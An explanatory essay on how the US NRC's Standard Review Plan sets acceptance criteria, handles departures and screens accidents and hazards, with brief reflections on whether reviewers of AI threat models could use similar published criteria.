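# Acceptance criteria in the US nuclear Standard Review Plan, and whether AI threat model review could use them

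## The Standard Review Plan and the documents it is used to review

The *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* (NUREG-0800) is the manual that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follow when they review an application to build or run a nuclear power plant. For each part of a plant, it sets out what the reviewer should examine, which rules apply, what the staff will accept as meeting those rules, and what the reviewer should conclude before the part can pass. The NRC publishes the plan, so applicants and the public can read the same instructions as the reviewers. Its 19 chapters run from site characteristics to severe accidents. The NRC wrote them for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, and its staff adapt them for other types.

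### The application and the finding

Most applicants are electricity companies that want to own and operate a plant, though a reactor designer can also apply for approval of a standard design. The two main licensing routes are in Parts 50 and 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Under Part 50, an applicant first seeks a construction permit and later an operating licence. Under Part 52, an applicant can seek one combined licence, and the NRC can settle questions about a design or a site before anyone proposes to build.

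On either route the staff mainly review a safety analysis report, which is the applicant's own account of the plant. It covers the site and its natural hazards, the design of the structures and systems, how they will be operated and tested, and calculations of what would happen if equipment failed. A Part 50 applicant submits a preliminary version for the construction permit and a final version for the operating licence. Regulatory Guide 1.70 sets out the report's format, and the chapters of its companion document, the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, follow the same numbering. The abstract of the plan's 1975 edition adds that the applicant should already have done enough design and analysis to conclude that the plant is safe.

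The rule on what the report must contain, 10 CFR 50.34, has hardly changed since 1968. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a revision that would make the detail in a preliminary report depend on the findings the agency has to make at that stage, and would remove much of the language specific to light-water reactors (POWER, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The NRC hopes to send a final rule to its commissioners around the turn of the year.

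Those findings go back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* that before licensing a reactor to operate, the regulator must make a positive finding that operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". A construction permit required only reasonable assurance that someone could build and safely operate a plant of the general type proposed. The Act does not define adequate protection, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The NRC's own rules set the standard of confidence as reasonable assurance. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called that standard the hallmark of many of the agency's safety regulations. Another rule, 10 CFR 50.40, forbids a licence that in the Commission's opinion would be "inimical" to public health and safety.

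None of this gives a reviewer a number to work with. The detailed regulations beneath the standard make it usable. In the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), opponents of the Maine Yankee plant argued that the agency should have decided whether the plant was safe separately from whether it met the regulations. The court disagreed and upheld the licence. Licensing therefore depends heavily on how the staff decide that an applicant has met the regulations, and the review plan organises that work.

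### How a light-water reactor can release radioactivity

Nearly all the radioactive material in a plant is in the fuel, and four barriers stand between it and the public. The first is the fuel's own material, ceramic pellets of uranium dioxide that trap most of the products of fission. The second is the cladding, the long sealed tubes of zirconium alloy that contain the pellets. The third is the coolant system around these tubes, a steel vessel and pipes that hold water under high pressure. The fourth is the containment, a thick-walled building designed to hold whatever escapes from the other three.

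A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because fission products continue to decay. Just after shutdown, they still give off around 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power. If a pipe breaks and the water drains away, the fuel heats up, and the cladding tubes swell, react with steam and burst. Radioactive gases then pass through the broken pipe into the containment, and from there they can leak outside. Much of the review plan is organized around these parts of the plant. Chapter 4 covers the fuel and cladding, Chapter 5 the coolant system, Chapter 6 the containment and emergency cooling, and Chapter 15 the accidents that would test them all.

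### From staff practice to published plan

The Standard Review Plan began as an attempt to write down what reviewers were already doing. In the spring of 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, had about 70 professionals working on safety reviews. By the end of 1974 it had about 220, many of them well qualified but new to the way the agency worked. To address this, about 30 scientists and engineers were drafting some 220 plans, one for each major subsection of the safety analysis report, alongside their ordinary work. Schroeder, the acting deputy director for technical review, described this effort in *Implementation of Standard Review Plans* (1974), a talk to an industry workshop.

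Management had told the authors to record current practice and not to add anything new. Schroeder called the result a "snapshot". He knew that many in the audience would suspect "ratchets", the industry's word for requirements that gradually get stricter, and he conceded that writing practice down would reveal details they had not noticed before. In doing this work, the staff also found areas where they had no adequate criteria, and they referred these to the office that wrote regulatory guides.

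The NRC issued the collection in 1975 as NUREG-75/087, and an office letter that August made it a routine tool. The letter, which the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1996) quotes in its draft introduction, described the collection as the result of "hundreds of conscious choices made by the staff and by the nuclear industry" and as "the most definitive basis available" for the agency's interpretation of an acceptable level of safety. These descriptions are slightly at odds, because the staff had built up their standard of safety case by case rather than deriving it from the regulations.

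That became a problem after March 1979, when a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania let coolant escape and about half the core melted. In the transcript of the NRC's *Discussion of Commission Program to Review Operating License Applications* (1980), Commissioner Peter Bradford said the agency's assurance that plants were safe rested on a chain from staff experience to the review plan to the regulations, and that the chain had missing links. He said that when events forced a close look at a plant, the Commission found that it had "reasonable assurance of something very different from what actually exists".

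Harold Denton, who ran the reactor office, shared the worry but thought part of the remedy lay with the utilities. He replied that the agency could never match the thousands of engineers who design plants, and that utilities needed the competence to check what they were buying. He also agreed to revise the plan so that every regulation had a matching area of review. His colleague Edson Case warned that a section might cite a design criterion without covering everything that criterion required. In 1980 Congress also passed a law calling for documented compliance with regulations "of particular safety significance". According to an NRC staff paper, the agency proposed that October a rule on departures from the review plan, with wording that closely followed the law.

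The revised plan appeared in July 1981 as NUREG-0800. The revision was meant to identify the requirements for each topic more completely, describe more fully how a reviewer determines that an applicant has met them, and add new positions, including those that came out of Three Mile Island. The second large revision took much longer. The NRC started an update programme in 1991 and produced a draft in 1996, but the Commission did not order a full refresh until 2005, when it wanted current guidance for a new generation of reactors and reviewers. According to the NRC's *NUREG-0800, Standard Review Plan, Introduction* (2011), itself a draft, the staff then brought the schedule forward to March 2007. Sections have their own revision dates, and the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* lists a separate introduction for small modular reactors from 2014. More change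 is likely, since an executive order of May 2025 requires what the NRC (2026) describes as a wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance.

### The parts of a section

Every section has the same layout. Section 9.2.1, used here as an example, covers the station service water system, which carries heat from plant equipment to a river, lake or other final heat sink.

A section opens with the review responsibilities, which name the NRC branch that leads the review and the branches that assist. In 1975, for example, the NRC's *Standard Review Plan, Section 7.4 Systems Required for Safe Shutdown* gave the lead to the electrical and instrumentation branch and listed five others in support. Murley (1987), in *NRR Office Letter No. 800*, made the lead branch responsible for revising its sections even when another office does most of the work. The NRC now keeps the branch assignments in a separate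 document.

The areas of review come next. They set the scope of the review by listing the systems, components, analyses and data to examine, and any information that other branches must provide before the reviewer can finish.

The acceptance criteria come next, in two layers. The first lists the applicable binding requirements. The second gives specific solutions that the staff already regard as meeting those requirements, often because they accepted the same solution in an earlier case. One criterion for the service water system is that it can carry the combined heat load of the equipment it serves in normal operation and in an accident, even if the plant loses outside power and a single failure occurs.

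The review procedures set out the reviewer's work step by step, and they vary a good deal in depth. Schroeder explained that in some areas the reviewer only checks that the applicant has specified the right codes and standards, while in others the reviewer studies the design methods in detail or the staff run their own calculations.

The evaluation findings part sets out the type of conclusion the reviewer should be able to support. The staff include such a conclusion in their published safety evaluation report and describe what they emphasised, what the applicant changed, what remains unresolved, and why they accepted any departure from the plan. The implementation part explains how the staff intend to use the section and which edition applies. An applicant compares its plant with the edition in force six months before the NRC dockets the application, but the staff use the one in force when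 they do the review. The section ends with a list of references.

The review is an audit, so reviewers do not carry out every step for every plant. In the 1980 meeting, Denton compared it to the work of the tax authorities, who do not check every line of every return. *NRR Office Letter No. 2, Revision 2* (Denton, 1982) allowed reviewers to leave out or stress parts of a section if management approved and the safety evaluation report recorded it. Reviewers could not relax a section's requirements or add to them on their own authority. A reviewer who thought public safety required more had to take the matter to management first.

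### From statute to review plan

The review plan is the lowest and most detailed level in a chain of authority. The table follows one concern, earthquakes and other natural hazards, down to the service water system.

| Level | What it provides in this case | Binding on the applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | A licensed plant must give adequate protection to the public | Yes |
| Regulations, 10 CFR Part 50 | What an application must contain and what the NRC must find | Yes |
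| General Design Criterion 2 | Important equipment must withstand natural phenomena such as earthquakes and floods | Yes, except for plants with construction permits from before 1971 |
| Regulatory Guide 1.29 | Identifies the equipment that must keep working through an earthquake | No |
| Review plan, Section 9.2.1 | The staff will accept a service water system that follows the guide | No |

The General Design Criteria are broad design requirements in Appendix A to Part 50, and they have the force of regulation. In a case about the criterion on emergency cooling, the D.C. Circuit observed that an agency must obey its own regulations as well as its statute. Regulatory guides and the review plan do not have that force. The notice at the head of the 2007 sections of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007) states that the plan is not a substitute for the regulations and that "compliance with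 it is not required", although an applicant must identify and justify any differences from its criteria.

A reviewer reasons from the bottom of the table to the top. If the service water system follows the guide, it satisfies Criterion 2 on that point, and hundreds of such findings support the conclusion that the plant gives adequate protection. Bradford complained about this inference in 1980. The inference holds only if the criteria at the bottom of the table cover what the regulations require and the plant as built matches the one in the application.

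### The question for AI

Developers of advanced AI systems have a task somewhat like the applicant's when they write threat models. A threat model is an account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm, including who or what acts, by which steps, through which capabilities, and past which safeguards. One might describe a person with little training in biology who gets around a chatbot's refusals and uses its advice to make a dangerous pathogen. Another might describe a system that acts against its developer's intentions without any human attacker. Someone has to judge whether the account is complete and whether the evidence supports its conclusion, much as an NRC reviewer judges a safety analysis report. NRC reviewers use criteria that applicants can read before they apply. Could reviewers of AI threat models also work from criteria published in advance?

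## What an acceptance criterion is and how an applicant may depart from it

An acceptance criterion is a condition that the NRC publishes in advance. If an applicant meets it, a reviewer will accept that the applicant satisfies a particular regulation. There may be other ways to satisfy the regulation, so missing a criterion does not by itself break any rule. The criterion is only the NRC staff's position, and an opponent in a licensing hearing can still argue that a plant that meets it falls short of the regulation.

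In its 2014 introduction to the plan for small modular reactors, the NRC divides the criteria into two types. Design-based criteria cover things like a component's materials and whether the component suits its operating conditions. Performance-based criteria cover what the component can do and how reliably it does it.

### Similar terms with different legal force

The NRC also uses "acceptance criteria" for limits in some regulations, which bind the applicant. For example, 10 CFR 50.46 limits what may happen to the fuel after a break in the coolant system. A plant must stay within those limits unless the NRC grants an exemption, which is formal permission not to follow a regulation. The review plan also includes these limits, but they are binding because they are in the regulation.

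The General Design Criteria are also binding, but they are broad. Criterion 27, for example, requires the systems that control the chain reaction to preserve the ability to cool the core after an accident, with a margin for control rods that stick. It specifies no temperature or method of calculation, so the staff need something more detailed to review against. The General Design Criteria are minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those the agency had already licensed, and only guidance for other types of reactor.

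Regulatory guides, like the review plan, are not binding. Many of the plan's criteria do little more than cite a guide, as the one for the service water system does. Others cite branch technical positions, appendices that record how the staff settled a similar problem in an earlier case.

Reviewers apply the review plan's acceptance criteria to a design on paper. "Inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria", or ITAAC, come later, when the staff check that a plant built under a combined licence matches the design they approved. Each entry pairs a check, such as a pressure test, with the result the finished plant must show. The NRC must find that the plant has met all the ITAAC criteria before the owner can load fuel and operate it.

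Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only plants to have gone through Part 52 licensing and construction and into commercial operation. Their design approval included a large body of information that the owner could not change without the NRC's consent, and construction involved nearly 200 licence amendments. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's July 2026 proposal to revise the reactor rules, says that some of these changes had little or no safety significance. In one example, the owner needed an amendment to edit a bibliography. The NRC uses Vogtle to argue for looser rules, but the case is still good evidence that binding detail can take up reviewers' time without making a plant safer.

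### The duty to list every difference

10 CFR 50.34(h) requires applicants to include in their applications an evaluation of the plant against the review plan. They must identify and describe "all differences in design features, analytical techniques, and procedural measures" between their proposal and the acceptance criteria, and explain how each alternative is an acceptable way of complying with the regulation on which the criterion is based.

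The Commission approved this rule in March 1982. For light-water plants, it applies to operating licence applications that the NRC dockets after 17 May 1982. The applicant uses the edition of the plan in force on that date or the edition in force six months before docketing, whichever is later. Part 52 has parallel provisions that use only the six-month date, including 52.47(a)(9) for design certifications and 52.79(a)(41) for combined licences. Their wording is nearly identical, and FindLaw's text of the provision for standard design approvals is an example.

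Suppose an applicant does not want to follow Regulatory Guide 1.29, the guide on earthquakes, for its service water system. It must say so, describe what it will do instead, and show that the system would still withstand an earthquake as General Design Criterion 2 requires. It does not have to show that the guide is wrong. The reviewer examines the argument and accepts the departure if the argument is sound.

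The criteria are harder to avoid than their legal status suggests, because an applicant who departs from the plan is expected to give the staff enough information to evaluate the alternative independently, which takes time and money on both sides. Following the plan lets an applicant rely on a judgment the staff have already made.

The test for an alternative can also become stricter in practice. The NRC's *Introduction* (2023), a draft revision of the section that opens the plan's accident chapter, would have reviewers decide whether alternative criteria are "equivalent or more conservative, in function and consequences" than the current ones. Under 50.34(h), an alternative is compared with the regulation instead. A criterion may contain more margin than the regulation needs, so an alternative that gave up some of that margin could pass the rule's test but fail the draft's.

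The duty to list differences is one of the more useful parts of this system for a review of AI threat models, because it would let reviewers publish criteria without having to foresee every sound method. A developer with a different kind of evidence would identify how it differs from the criteria and argue for it. But the developer would need an underlying requirement to argue that the evidence meets, as the regulation provides in the nuclear case. Without one, a reviewer could only ask whether the alternative resembles the published criterion.

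### Review standards written for one design

The NRC wrote most of the plan with large reactors in mind, and some designs differ from it in so many places that a list of the differences would be unwieldy. In 2010 the Commission told the staff to develop a separate review plan for each small modular reactor design, meaning light-water designs that generate up to 300 megawatts of electricity per module. It wanted the staff to spend most of their effort on the equipment that matters most to safety.

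The result was the design-specific review standard. According to the NRC's 2014 introduction, the staff go through the ordinary plan and decide whether to use each section as it is, modify it, replace it or drop it. They publish these decisions in a table called a safety review matrix. The work starts before the company applies, when it shares its developing design and early results from its probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how often accident sequences occur and what they cause. The staff aim to publish a draft standard a year before the application arrives and a final one by the time they docket it. The applicant can then list its differences from this standard instead of from the ordinary plan. Companies that opt out go through an ordinary review.

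These standards also change how closely the staff review each part of the plant. The staff sort equipment into four categories by whether it is safety-related and whether it contributes much to risk. For some equipment, they can rely on evidence that the applicant meets other requirements, such as those for quality assurance and testing, instead of a technical analysis. They assess training, operating procedures and other organisational matters by the traditional methods, because the NRC had no accepted way to quantify their contribution to risk.

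A design-specific standard gives the applicant criteria that fit its reactor before the formal review begins. The staff write those criteria while learning about the design from the company they will review. This makes publishing the draft more important, because it lets outsiders see which of the usual criteria the staff have dropped.

### NuScale and General Design Criterion 27

In 2016 the staff issued a design-specific standard for NuScale Power, which applied at the end of that year for certification of a plant with up to 12 small reactor modules. One feature of the design did not meet General Design Criterion 27 as the staff read it.

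When something goes wrong in a NuScale module, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Passive systems then remove the remaining heat without pumps or operator action. As the water cools, it becomes denser and slows neutrons more effectively, which favours the chain reaction. The safety analysis must also assume that the most effective control rod has stuck outside the core. Under some conditions, the reactor could then start up again at low power. The plant had a system that could prevent this by adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, but the analysis could not rely on it because it was not safety-related.

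Criterion 27 mentions only the ability to cool the core, and NuScale's passive systems could remove the heat if the reactor restarted at low power. But the staff read the criterion as also requiring the reactor to stay shut down beyond the short term, using only safety-related equipment and even with a stuck rod. NuScale therefore asked for an exemption and proposed its own criterion. The plant would always have to preserve the ability to cool the core, but it would have to stay shut down when cold only if all the rods had gone in.

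The general test for an exemption is in 10 CFR 50.12. The exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with the common defence and security. There must also be special circumstances, for example that applying the rule is not necessary to achieve its purpose. This test is too general to settle a question about a reactor restarting, so the staff developed more specific conditions and presented them to the Commission in SECY-18-0099 in October 2018. A restart must not cause the fuel cladding to fail. The combination of failures and conditions that leads to a restart must not be expected during a module's life. The added risk at a plant with several modules must not seriously reduce the margin to the Commission's goals for core damage and large releases.

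The condition on cladding was stricter than usual. The review plan's criteria allow some fuel damage in an accident that nobody expects during a plant's life. For this case, the staff applied the fuel limits that normally cover events expected at least once in a plant's life, in effect letting NuScale drop one safeguard in return for a tighter limit elsewhere.

The staff concluded that the design met the conditions and approved it in 2020. The Commission certified it, with the exemption, in 2023. In its 2023 draft guidance, the NRC tells reviewers to check that reactors with passive safety systems stay shut down beyond the short term, and cites the NuScale paper as an example.

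The departure succeeded, but it was not very predictable. Although NuScale had a review standard written for its own design, the conditions that decided this issue appeared almost two years after NuScale applied. The difficulty arose because the design-specific criteria had not settled what a broad requirement meant.

### The British alternative

In Britain, the operator's licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires the operator itself to produce an adequate safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe for its stated use. British law also requires the operator to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. In practice, it must adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

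ONR's inspectors judge the case against the *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities*, which ONR published in its current form in 2014 and revised in 2020. Like the American review plan, the principles are guidance for the regulator's own staff, and operators can read them. They include numerical targets, most of which have two levels. A new plant should at least meet the Basic Safety Level. The Basic Safety Objective is stricter, and inspectors need not press for further improvement once a plant meets it. A plant between the two levels can still fail if the operator has overlooked a reasonable way to make it safer.

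This is the main difference from an American acceptance criterion, which requires nothing more of an applicant that has met it. A British operator with NuScale's restart problem would not have needed an exemption from a rule like Criterion 27, but it would probably have had to explain why it could not reasonably upgrade the boron system so that the safety analysis could rely on it. In the United States, NuScale needed only to satisfy the conditions for the exemption.

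Supporters of the British approach argue that it makes the operator think through its own hazards and suits new technology, because the regulator does not need to write rules for it first. Critics usually complain that it is hard to know in advance how much is enough. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review commissioned by the British government, called the system too complex and argued that excessive caution was adding cost out of proportion to the safety gained.

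People who write a safety case can also end up merely defending a conclusion they already hold. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the loss, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A list of hazards that every case had to address might have made that assumption harder to maintain.

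Supporters of the American system stress consistency. The NRC says the main purpose of its plan is to ensure the quality and uniformity of reviews, and outsiders can check a review against published criteria. But the criteria become outdated because they reflect the reactors and methods that the staff knew when they wrote them, and an applicant may concentrate on meeting them without asking what they omit.

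The two systems overlap more than this comparison suggests, since British inspectors use numerical targets and American reviewers accept alternatives. The trade-off between them also appears within the American system. POWER reported that on 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed removing from its radiation rules the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which closely resembles the British duty. Officials said the requirement had created open-ended and subjective expectations at very low doses, and they proposed replacing it with explicit numerical limits.

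### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 proposal

On the same day, the NRC proposed to loosen some of its numerical criteria for reactors. Both proposals respond to Executive Order 14300, President Trump's May 2025 order for a wholesale revision of the agency's rules. The order calls for strict limits on when the NRC can demand changes to a reactor already under construction, and for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" that keep safety assessments focused on credible risks.

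The reactor proposal is 553 pages long and contains 17 sets of changes. They include new thresholds for sorting accidents by frequency and a new way for companies to show that their computer models are credible. Others would allow 40-year licence renewals, scale emergency planning to the reactor's risk, and let companies build more of a plant before they have a licence. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save the agency and industry a total of $1.86 billion, or about $800 million when future savings are discounted at 7 per cent a year.

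The NRC says that many regulations contain acceptance criteria in the form of fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose, which reflect the knowledge of their time. A company with a better method or an unusual design then has to seek an exemption. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, called exemptions "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear", according to POWER. The agency considered rewriting the limits one by one but judged that this would take too many resources and might disrupt the licences of existing plants. It instead proposed two new sections, 10 CFR 50.220 and 52.220, which would provide a general way to depart from the limits.

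| What the applicant departs from | Current practice | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion in the review plan | List the difference and show that the alternative meets the regulation | Outside the scope of 50.220 and 52.220 |
| A General Design Criterion | Request an exemption | Justify the deviation in the application |
| A criterion written into a regulation | Request an exemption | Propose an alternative under 50.220 or 52.220 |
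| A requirement on codes and standards in 10 CFR 50.55a | Request an alternative to some parts of the rule | Request an alternative to any part of the rule |

Under 50.220, the applicant would name the regulation and the criterion it wants to replace. It would then state its own criterion, including performance targets or the method for setting them, and describe how it arrived at them. It would have to use a risk assessment to show that the new criterion provides safety equivalent to the old one's. The plant would also need sufficient safety margins and adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. A panel of people who know the plant or design would evaluate the alternative. After approval, the company would monitor performance and make changes if the criterion stopped being valid.

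The applicant would also have to assess the combined effect of all its alternatives, because changes that each look harmless when approved case by case could together use up the plant's safety margin.

50.220 requires safety equivalent to that provided by the criterion being replaced, which is more demanding than the exemption standard of no undue risk. Unlike an exemption, though, it does not require the applicant to show special circumstances. A company whose design poses no undue risk but falls short of the level of safety the existing criterion provides would presumably still need an exemption.

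For the General Design Criteria, the proposed rule mostly changes procedure. The NRC says that its review of the justification would stay the same. Under the new rule, NuScale could have made its case within the application, but the staff would still have had to decide what to require of a reactor that might restart. The proposal does change the substance of one criterion, Criterion 28, which currently requires applicants to analyse accidents in which a control rod is ejected from the core or drops out of it. Applicants could instead propose a different accident that suits their design.

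The NRC plans to keep a record of the alternative criteria it approves, with references to the reasons for each approval, so that later applicants can use them. The review plan began in much the same way. If the agency keeps the record public and gives its reasons in enough detail, each approved departure could become a new published criterion. A list of approvals without reasons would be less useful, because a later applicant could not tell whether the reasons applied to its plant.

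A draft guide, DG-1464, describes what an application under the new sections should contain. The NRC accepts that the guidance will have to be broad because companies might propose a range of alternatives, and it encourages them to talk to the staff before they apply. Some of the predictability that published criteria now provide would therefore depend on these early discussions. Nieh acknowledged to POWER that the new options could be difficult to use in practice, and so discourage later applicants.

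The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, and comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). It was one of eight proposed rules with comment periods in July and August. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, called the period "an extraordinarily busy summer" for the agency and its stakeholders.

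In September the NRC proposed a second broad set of reactor rule changes. In October it completed a narrower rule that lets applicants use evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that this was the first major change to the reactor regulations to become final under the order. The July proposal was therefore not yet in force, and applicants who wanted to depart from a criterion in a regulation still needed an exemption.

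## Which accidents and hazards an applicant must analyse

A plant could meet every acceptance criterion for temperature, pressure and dose and still be unsafe if its safety analysis report left out an important accident. NRC reviewers therefore have to judge the list of accidents as well as the calculations. Their main instructions are in Section 15.0 of the review plan, which opens the accident chapter. The NRC's 2023 draft revision of that section reorganised the criteria but reaffirmed the 2007 technical guidance.

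### The search for initiating events

An initiating event is the failure, error or outside hazard that starts an accident sequence. A pump might stop, an operator might open the wrong valve, or a storm might bring down the power lines. The reviewer must make sure the applicant has carried out a "systematic and comprehensive search" for these events, based on the plant's own design and site.

Section 15.0 gives 23 examples of frequent events and eight of rare accidents from past reviews. An applicant cannot simply copy them, because the NRC warns that a new design may need a different set. The NRC also expects applicants with unusual sites or advanced designs to consider events beyond those in the General Design Criteria.

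The NRC also expects applicants to learn from plants already in operation. *Transient and Accident Analyses*, the part of Regulatory Guide 1.206 that tells applicants for a combined licence what to submit on accidents, lists 24 warnings that the agency has sent to plant owners. They cover problems such as debris clogging the strainers of emergency pumps and cracks in the reactor vessel head. The applicant should show that its analyses reflect these warnings, including any issued up to six months before it applies. The guide says that its lists may be incomplete and that the applicant is responsible for finding anything else relevant.

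An early draft of the NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a guide for reactors of any type, said the list of events has to cover every source of radioactivity at the plant, every internal and external hazard, and every operating state. A list built around a reactor at full power could miss a leak from the spent fuel pool, or a loss of cooling during refuelling, when workers have opened the coolant system and taken some equipment out of service. The NRC has since issued the final guide.

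### Sorting by frequency and by effect

The applicant then sorts the events by how often it expects them. An anticipated operational occurrence (AOO) is an event expected one or more times in a plant's life, such as a loss of outside power. A postulated accident is an event the applicant analyses even though nobody expects it during the plant's life, such as a break in the largest coolant pipe. A beyond-design-basis event is one the NRC judged too unlikely to include in the design basis, though the NRC regulates a few such events by separate rules.

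An event's category determines which limits apply. The NRC wants every AOO and postulated accident to carry about the same low risk, so a frequent event must do very little damage, while a rare one may do more. Putting an event in the wrong category would therefore let a plant pass by meeting the wrong limits.

These definitions refer to the life of a single plant. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water to make steam. Several of these tubes have ruptured at US plants since 1975, but a rupture still counts as a postulated accident rather than an expected event, because any one plant will probably never have one.

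The second sorting is by effect on the plant. The plan uses seven types, and each can include both frequent and rare events.

| Effect on the plant | Example of an AOO | Example of a postulated accident |
|---|---|---|
| Too much heat removed from the coolant | Feedwater heaters fail and colder water arrives | A main steam pipe breaks |
| Too little heat removed from the coolant | The turbine trips | A main feedwater pipe breaks |
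| Coolant flow falls | The pumps lose power | A pump seizes |
| The chain reaction speeds up or becomes uneven | A control rod withdraws by mistake | Pressure ejects a control rod from the core |
| Too much coolant | Emergency cooling pumps start by mistake | No standard example |
| Too little coolant | A relief valve opens by mistake | The largest coolant pipe breaks |
| Radioactivity escapes from another part of the plant | No standard example | Workers drop a fuel assembly |

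This arrangement helps the reviewer look for gaps. An initiating event can have many causes, but there are only a few ways to upset the balance of heat, coolant and nuclear reaction in a core. If an applicant analysed no event in which coolant flow falls, the reviewer would notice the omission even without knowing what might stop the pumps. However, the event types come from experience with light-water reactors, and Regulatory Guide 1.206 allows applicants with unusual designs to define additional types.

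### Limiting cases

Sorting also reduces the work, because the applicant has to analyse only the limiting case in detail within each combination of type and frequency. The limiting case is the version of an event that comes closest to breaking a given limit. For the other cases, the NRC accepts a reasoned explanation of why they are less severe, with a reference to the analysis of the limiting case.

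One event can have several limiting cases, because the assumptions that are worst for one limit may be harmless for another. Section 15.0 uses a turbine trip as its example. When the turbine trips, valves cut off its steam. Heat builds up in the coolant, which expands and raises the pressure. To test the strength of the coolant system, an analyst can assume that the sprays and relief valves that normally hold pressure down do not work. To test the fuel, the analyst can assume that they do work, because water boils more easily at lower pressure, and a film of steam over the cladding insulates it and lets it overheat. An applicant who ran only the high-pressure case could therefore miss the worst case for the fuel.

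The analyst must also assume that ordinary equipment behaves in whichever permitted way makes the outcome worst. For example, if a control rod withdraws by mistake, the analyst must assume that the main feedwater controls keep working, and cannot assume a breakdown that would end the event early.

Reviewers look closely at any claim that one event covers another. If two events differ only in how fast a valve closes, the faster closure will probably produce the higher pressure. But the NRC wants much more justification when an applicant claims that an AOO of one type covers a postulated accident of another type, because the plant's systems may interact in ways that a simple comparison misses.

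### Screening hazards from outside the plant

Section 2.2.3 of the review plan covers accidents at nearby factories, pipelines, railways, ports and military sites. An explosion might damage a building, for example, or a cloud of toxic gas might disable the people in the control room. No site is free of such hazards, so under the plan, probability determines which ones the plant's design must withstand.

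A hazard belongs in the design basis if its chance of causing a release above the NRC's dose guidelines is about one in ten million a year or more. Data on such rare events are often too poor for an accurate estimate. In that case, the staff can accept an estimate of about one in a million a year if reasonable qualitative arguments show that the true figure is lower. For example, an applicant might argue that its calculation assumed every tanker was full and the wind always blew towards the plant.

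Section 3.5.1.6 covers aircraft and begins with a distance test. An airport between 5 and 10 miles away needs no further analysis if its annual number of take-offs and landings is below 500 times the square of the distance in miles, or 32,000 at 8 miles. Beyond 10 miles, the multiplier is 1,000. The plant should also be at least 2 miles from the edge of any federal airway and, in most cases, 5 miles from military training routes.

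A plant that fails one of these tests has to estimate the chance of a crash. For an airway, the formula is

P = C × N × A / w

where P is the expected number of crashes into the plant per year, C is the crash rate per mile flown, N is the number of flights per year, A is the effective area of the plant in square miles, and w is the width of the airway in miles. The effective area is larger than the ground the buildings stand on, because a descending aircraft can hit the side of a tall building or skid into it. If the plant is outside the airway, the analyst adds twice the distance from its edge to the width.

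Suppose a plant with an effective area of 0.02 square miles lies under an airway 10 miles wide that carries 50,000 commercial flights a year. The plan gives a crash rate of 4 in 10 billion per mile for commercial aircraft. Multiplying this by the number of flights gives 0.00002 crashes a year for each mile of the route. Dividing by the airway's width gives 0.000002 crashes a year for each square mile under it. Multiplying by the plant's effective area gives 0.00000004 crashes a year, or one in 25 million years. This is below the criterion of one in ten million a year, but the applicant would still have to add the risk from any nearby airports and military routes.

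With 150,000 flights, the estimate would be about one in 8 million, slightly above the criterion. The applicant could then refine it, for instance by showing that some of the buildings could survive the impact of a small aircraft. The formula is crude because it assumes crashes are spread evenly across the airway and treats every stretch of sky the same. But a reviewer can check each input separately and see how much the result depends on it.

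The method works because airlines fly millions of flights a year and investigators record the crashes. AI developers could not screen out most misuse scenarios this way, because nobody has a comparable record of attempted and successful misuse, and because an attacker, unlike a failing aircraft, chooses the target.

The NRC sets the design level for a natural hazard by how rarely the hazard would exceed it. Its guides on tornadoes and hurricanes use wind speeds that have about a one in ten million chance of being exceeded at the site each year. For earthquakes, the NRC aims for about a one in 100,000 chance each year that important structures begin to deform permanently. The draft guides that accompany the agency's July 2026 proposal would make these levels depend more on what the equipment does. According to an NRC document on the drafts, equipment whose failure would do more harm would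 have to withstand rarer events. Parts of this approach already exist in separate guides, but the agency has never had a comprehensive version.

### What the lists missed

Four well-known problems show how a plant can still be exposed when its accident list looks complete. Three involved events that were already on the list, but in combinations the applicant did not have to analyse.

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with a loss of feedwater, an ordinary AOO. A relief valve then opened as intended but stuck open. The 1975 review plan already had a section on a relief valve opening by mistake, and it also covered pipe breaks of all sizes. But the operators misread their instruments. They believed the system held too much water when it was losing water, and they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically.

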